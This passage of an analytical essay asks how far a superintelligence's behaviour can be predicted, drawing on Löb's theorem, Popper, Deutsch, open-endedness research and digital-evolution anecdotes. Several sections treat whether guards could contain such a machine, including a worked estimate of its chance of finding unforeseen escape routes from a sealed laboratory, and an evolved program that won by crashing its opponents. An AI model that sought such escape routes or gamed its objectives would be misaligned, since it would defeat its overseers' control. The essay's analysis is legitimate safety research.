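The first step only supposes that a proof of P exists, but Löb's theorem then gives an actual proof. Someone who has read the two programs can therefore deduce what both will do without running either. The prediction still holds if the programs learn of it, because each cooperates on the basis of the same conclusion. The programs can have different code, as long as PA can prove that each follows FairBot's rule. If PA proves only true statements, an opponent can't exploit FairBot by defecting, because PA won't prove that a defector cooperates, and FairBot will therefore defect too.

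Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs before deciding to defect, but Andrew Critch later proved a version of the result for programs that examine proofs only up to a certain length, provided the limit is large enough. A greater obstacle to using the result for forecasts about AI is that it requires agents with an explicit decision rule in their code, such as "cooperate if you find this proof", which trained neural networks don't have.

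### Trusting a successor's proofs

The theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate also makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor. Suppose an AI acts only when PA proves the act safe, and it designs a more capable AI that follows the same rule. By Vinge's principle, the first AI can't expect to foresee each of its successor's acts and check them one by one. It needs a general assurance that any act PA proves safe is actually safe.

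PA can't provide that assurance. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved "if PA proves that this act is safe, then the act is safe" about a particular act, it would prove that the act was safe. If PA proved the same statement about every act, it would prove that every act was safe, including the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 paper on AIs that modify themselves.

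The first AI could strengthen its axioms by adding to PA the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. It could then approve a successor that relied on PA alone, but that successor couldn't approve another like itself. With ten levels of such assumptions, an AI could approve a chain of ten successors, but each would reason from weaker axioms than the one before, even though the aim was to make them more capable.

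The obstacle applies to agents that demand this kind of proof. An agent could instead accept a high probability that its successor's reasoning is reliable, as people do when they trust a mathematician. Or it could prove something narrower, as with the courier's speed filter. The successor might also be safe even if its maker couldn't prove it. But Omohundro and Bostrom expect a superintelligence to preserve its goals as it improves itself. A forecaster who relies on their argument can't assume that the machine will be able to prove that its successors will preserve those goals.

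## Predicting agents that invent new methods

A forecaster who reasons from a list of an agent's known options will go wrong if the agent thinks of one that isn't on the list. Suppose a courier has a parcel to deliver, and a flood closes the motorway and the side streets. A forecaster who knows of no other route concludes that the parcel will be late, but the courier puts it on a train. A superintelligence could surprise people in this way far more often. Some philosophers argue that nobody can predict a process that depends on new ideas.

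### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. His targets were theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws by which history must unfold. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, divides the argument into five steps, which run roughly as follows:

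1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that resembles theoretical physics.
5. So the search for laws that fix the course of history is misguided.

Popper defends step 2 by arguing that people can't know today what they will only learn tomorrow. Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends of his day. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

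Popper found step 2 convincing but admitted that this reasoning didn't prove it. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his description of a separate proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. He meant this to cover calculating machines as well as human scientists. Like Wolpert's theorems, the proof limits what a predictor can know about itself, so it applies more to humanity's forecasts of its own science than to its forecasts of a machine. If people worked out a superintelligence's next discovery before the machine did, they would have made the discovery first. The machine's greater ability makes that unlikely, but logic doesn't rule it out.

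Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If the term means knowledge that people will have later but don't have now, then nobody has it now, but the definition doesn't show that any such knowledge will exist. Similarly, a professor could truthfully tell a class that nobody can know the right answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article still argues that unforeseen discoveries will shape history because they have done so in the past, which makes step 2 a very plausible inductive claim rather than a truth of logic.

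Step 3 is too broad, because some future events may not depend on discoveries. Popper accepted this, and said he had ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could influence the events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions. Popper thought that modern society was neither isolated nor repetitive, and the same would be true of a superintelligence that kept learning and dealing with the world.

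### Deutsch on creative machines

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, extends Popper's conclusion to probabilities. *The Unknowable Future*, from noah's notes, quotes his claim that if new knowledge will significantly affect a process, no good explanation can predict its outcome or even "the probability of an outcome". In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch imagines asking someone in 1900 what knowledge would let people produce as much electricity as they wanted in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. He considers the probability that AI will destroy civilisation unknowable for the same reason.

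In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the argument to artificial general intelligence, by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. Programmers have improved chess engines by confining their search more and more narrowly to lines of play that might win. A general intelligence could decide mid-game to aim for an interesting position instead, or invent a different game. Deutsch thinks such a program must be free to consider any idea, because its designers can't tell which ideas it will need. A machine built in 1900 that couldn't think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. He concludes that nobody can prove from the program's initial state "what it won't eventually think" without running it.

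This claim goes further than computational irreducibility, which rules out only shortcuts. But it is close to being true by definition, since Deutsch wouldn't call a program generally intelligent if its designers had put some ideas out of its reach. A forecaster would still have to find out whether a particular superintelligence was generally intelligent in this sense. Even running the program might not be enough, because it could have an idea for the first time after a thousand years. The claim also concerns only thoughts, not acts. A courier with a speed filter that it can't alter or bypass may think about driving at 100 kilometres an hour, but it won't do so.

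In the conversation with Deutsch, the psychologist Steven Pinker replies that a machine could be free to consider any idea without being free to adopt any goal. Deutsch answers that a creative system has to choose between options such as steam power and solar power, and that to choose well it needs values it can change. In his essay he describes objectives as ideas that a thinker continually revises. If he is right, inventiveness makes a superintelligence's final goal as hard to predict as its methods, and Bostrom is wrong to expect the machine to preserve that goal. However, steam and solar power are means. An agent whose final goal is cheap electricity can compare them by cost and change its choice repeatedly without changing that goal. Deutsch needs a further argument to show that final goals must change too.

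### What people can know about an inventor

Deutsch himself expects that people who enslaved these machines would eventually face a revolt, and that machines brought up as members of an open society would not in general become its enemies. He may be wrong, but neither forecast requires knowing the machines' future ideas. People can know general facts about a system that produces knowledge without knowing what it will discover, just as they can expect a chess engine to win without foreseeing its moves.

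In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would soon be doubling about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years for 50 years would multiply that by 2²⁵, or about 34 million, giving about 77 billion. In 2021 Apple released a processor with 57 billion, fairly close to the trend Moore predicted, though he had no way of knowing most of the inventions that would make this possible.

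Popper would have called Moore's observation a trend, not a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought trends can't support scientific predictions, because they may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Chip makers also increased processor clock speeds for decades, until the mid-2000s, when faster chips became too hot. A trend therefore supports an inductive forecast but can't guarantee it.

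Deutsch's claim about probabilities is harder to defend. Pinker cites research by Philip Tetlock in which people who put numbers on their expectations, and adjusted them as they learned more, regularly did better than pundits. Their probabilities were evidently informative, even though human ideas and decisions affected the events they were predicting. But most of the questions in Tetlock's best-known forecasting tournament were about the following year or so. Deutsch's doubts are more convincing about the distant future, because more discoveries can be made in the meantime.

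Whether an invention makes a forecast wrong also depends on what the forecast is. A new way of delivering a parcel makes the prediction that the courier will deliver it more likely to come true, but can falsify the prediction that the courier will fail because every known route is closed. Malthus wrongly made the second kind of prediction when he expected people to fail to feed themselves. For the same reason, a superintelligence's inventions are more likely to falsify the forecast "the guards will contain it" than the forecast "it will get what it wants", as long as the inventions don't change what it wants.

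Suppose there are ten ways out of a sealed laboratory that the guards haven't thought of, and the machine has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each. Its chance of finding at least one is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The guards can't do this calculation, because they don't know how many ways they have missed.

### Open-ended systems

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a mathematical definition of a system that keeps inventing. The system produces a series of *artifacts*, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer studies the artifacts up to time *t* and uses them to predict the one that will appear at a later time *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the size of the observer's error, and E its average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended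 for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- *Novelty*: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later time *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. If the observer stops studying at any point, less predictable artifacts always lie further ahead.
- *Learnability*: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. The more artifacts the observer has studied, the better the observer predicts any particular later one.

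For instance, suppose the expected error is *T* − *t*, the number of steps ahead. After we observe ten aircraft designs, the error is 5 for the fifteenth design and 10 for the twentieth, so the series is novel. After we observe fourteen, the error for the fifteenth has fallen to 1, so the series is also learnable.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition. Once viewers have learned how often each brightness occurs, they have nothing more to learn, and later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because studying the old channels doesn't help viewers predict the next one.

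Whether a system is open-ended can also depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, an aerospace engineering student and a superintelligent alien looking at the same aircraft designs. The mouse can't learn from the designs and the alien finds nothing new in them, so the system that produces them is open-ended only for the student.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, because it has to find solutions that people can't. If they are right, a superintelligence will always go on to surprise anyone who stops studying it. But this unpredictability is part of the definition of open-endedness, so calling a particular machine open-ended isn't evidence that it is unpredictable. Someone first has to show that the machine meets the definition. A superintelligence might not meet it forever, because a machine might surpass people in every domain and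 then stop improving.

The real systems that Hughes and colleagues consider meet the definition only within limits:

- *AlphaGo* is a program that learned to play the board game Go partly by playing against itself. They call it open-ended because human players learned from its moves while later versions went on finding new ways to beat them. Its discoveries are all about Go.
- *AdA* is an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty begins to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended for about a month.
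- *POET* trains agents on obstacle courses that evolve along with them. It will run out of novelty when the agents can handle every course that the simulation can produce.
- The large models of 2024 did not qualify, because developers had trained them on fixed collections of data. An observer who could learn everything in the data would eventually find nothing new, though a person with a limited memory might never reach that point. Hughes and colleagues expected that models which kept producing and testing new ideas could become open-ended.

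Even a system that meets the definition can be predictable in important ways. In the example where the error is *T* − *t*, an observer who keeps studying always predicts the next design with an error of only 1. The error also depends on what the observer is predicting. For example, AlphaGo's moves may stay surprising long after its victory over an amateur is certain.

Keeping up with a superintelligence could be much harder. Hughes and colleagues warn that its products might become too complicated for people to understand. Studying the system for longer would then not make it more predictable, so its products would no longer be learnable and the system would no longer be open-ended for human observers.

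### Can anyone list every use of a thing?

In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue that no one can list everything the parts of living things could do, which is the kind of list guards might hope to make for a machine's equipment. Physicists who study a pendulum know in advance that its position and momentum matter, and every state it can reach is a combination of the two. Longo and his colleagues argue that evolution keeps changing which quantities matter. For example, many fish control their depth with a swim bladder, which biologists think evolved from a primitive lung. A scientist who had seen only the lung would have had no reason to list depth control among its functions.

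Longo and colleagues conclude that the possible uses of a part are indefinite and have no order, so no algorithm can list them. Kauffman often gives the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or serve as the tip of a fishing spear.

A list that is too long to use is different from a list that can't exist. There are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins made of 200 amino acids. Longo and colleagues say that the universe couldn't make them all in 10³⁹ times its lifetime. Yet a short program with unlimited time could print all their formulas.

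The claim about uses may be true only of the vocabulary people use to describe the world. Whatever someone does with a screwdriver, its atoms move in some way, and physics provides a space that contains all such movements. Any English description of a use is also a finite string of characters, so a program that prints all such strings in order of length would eventually print every description, among far more strings of nonsense.

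Longo and colleagues have a partial answer. They accept that physics may fully explain how an existing heart works, but deny that a description of its particles includes the functions on which natural selection acts. Similarly, guards couldn't tell from a complete list of movements which ones to worry about. This makes the guards' task extremely difficult in practice, but it doesn't show that the future contains possibilities nobody could describe in advance.

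Physical limits still apply to any method the machine invents. If it receives one kilowatt of power and has no other source or store of energy, no device it invents can use more than 24 kilowatt-hours in a day.

### Growing complexity and undecidability

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) defines endless novelty without reference to an observer. It considers systems that start from a fully known state and follow a deterministic rule that a computer can carry out. Such a system is open-ended in a weak sense if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. This condition is too easy to meet, because even a program that prints every string of 0s and 1s in order satisfies it on some measures of complexity, including Kolmogorov complexity.

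They therefore define a *strong* version, in which complexity keeps growing without dropping significantly. They also use three measures that count random strings as simple, so a system can't score highly just by producing noise. They prove that, on these measures, any system with strong open-ended evolution must be undecidable. The system will produce complex states, but no algorithm can find them all in advance. Their example of such a system comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

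As with the halting problem, this limit doesn't apply to questions about a fixed number of steps. The theorem also assumes that the system has infinitely many possible states, which no machine with fixed memory has. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that similar measures of complexity would give the same result. A superintelligence could surprise people for centuries without having strong open-ended evolution, so the theorem doesn't show that its behaviour would be undecidable.

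### Unexpected solutions in practice

Long before the current generation of AI, computer programs were finding solutions that their makers hadn't foreseen. Many early examples come from digital evolution, in which a program makes random changes to a set of candidate solutions, keeps those that score best, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who answered a call on the field's mailing lists.

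One of the stories is about a 1997 course at the University of Texas, where students wrote programs to play noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, with five in a row needed to win. One student evolved a program that made moves extremely far from the others. Opposing programs tried to expand their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. It was easy to predict that evolution would favour programs that won, but the students had not expected one to win by crashing its opponents.

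In another story, from research published in 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved ways of walking for a six-legged robot. They wanted the fastest gait for every combination of what share of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk if all six feet touched the ground 0 per cent of the time, but in one evolved gait it turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers had ruled this out because they relied on an unstated premise, that a robot walks on its feet.

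These anecdotes show that such surprises happen, but not how often, because they were collected through a call for surprising stories. Some figures are available for a more recent system, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and an evolutionary search to keep the programs that score best. The company tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Someone who knew these figures could forecast reasonably well how often AlphaEvolve would improve on the best known solutions to a similar set of problems, without being able to produce any of the improvements.

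AlphaEvolve also found a new way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The ordinary method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, and applying it twice gives a method for two 4 × 4 matrices that takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Its developers had told it to look for methods with fewer multiplications, so they could expect it to try, but they couldn't have known beforehand that it would find one with 48.

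For 2 × 2 matrices, though, Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that no method of Strassen's kind can take fewer than seven multiplications. His proof includes methods that nobody has thought of yet, so a superintelligence will never find one of that kind that takes six.
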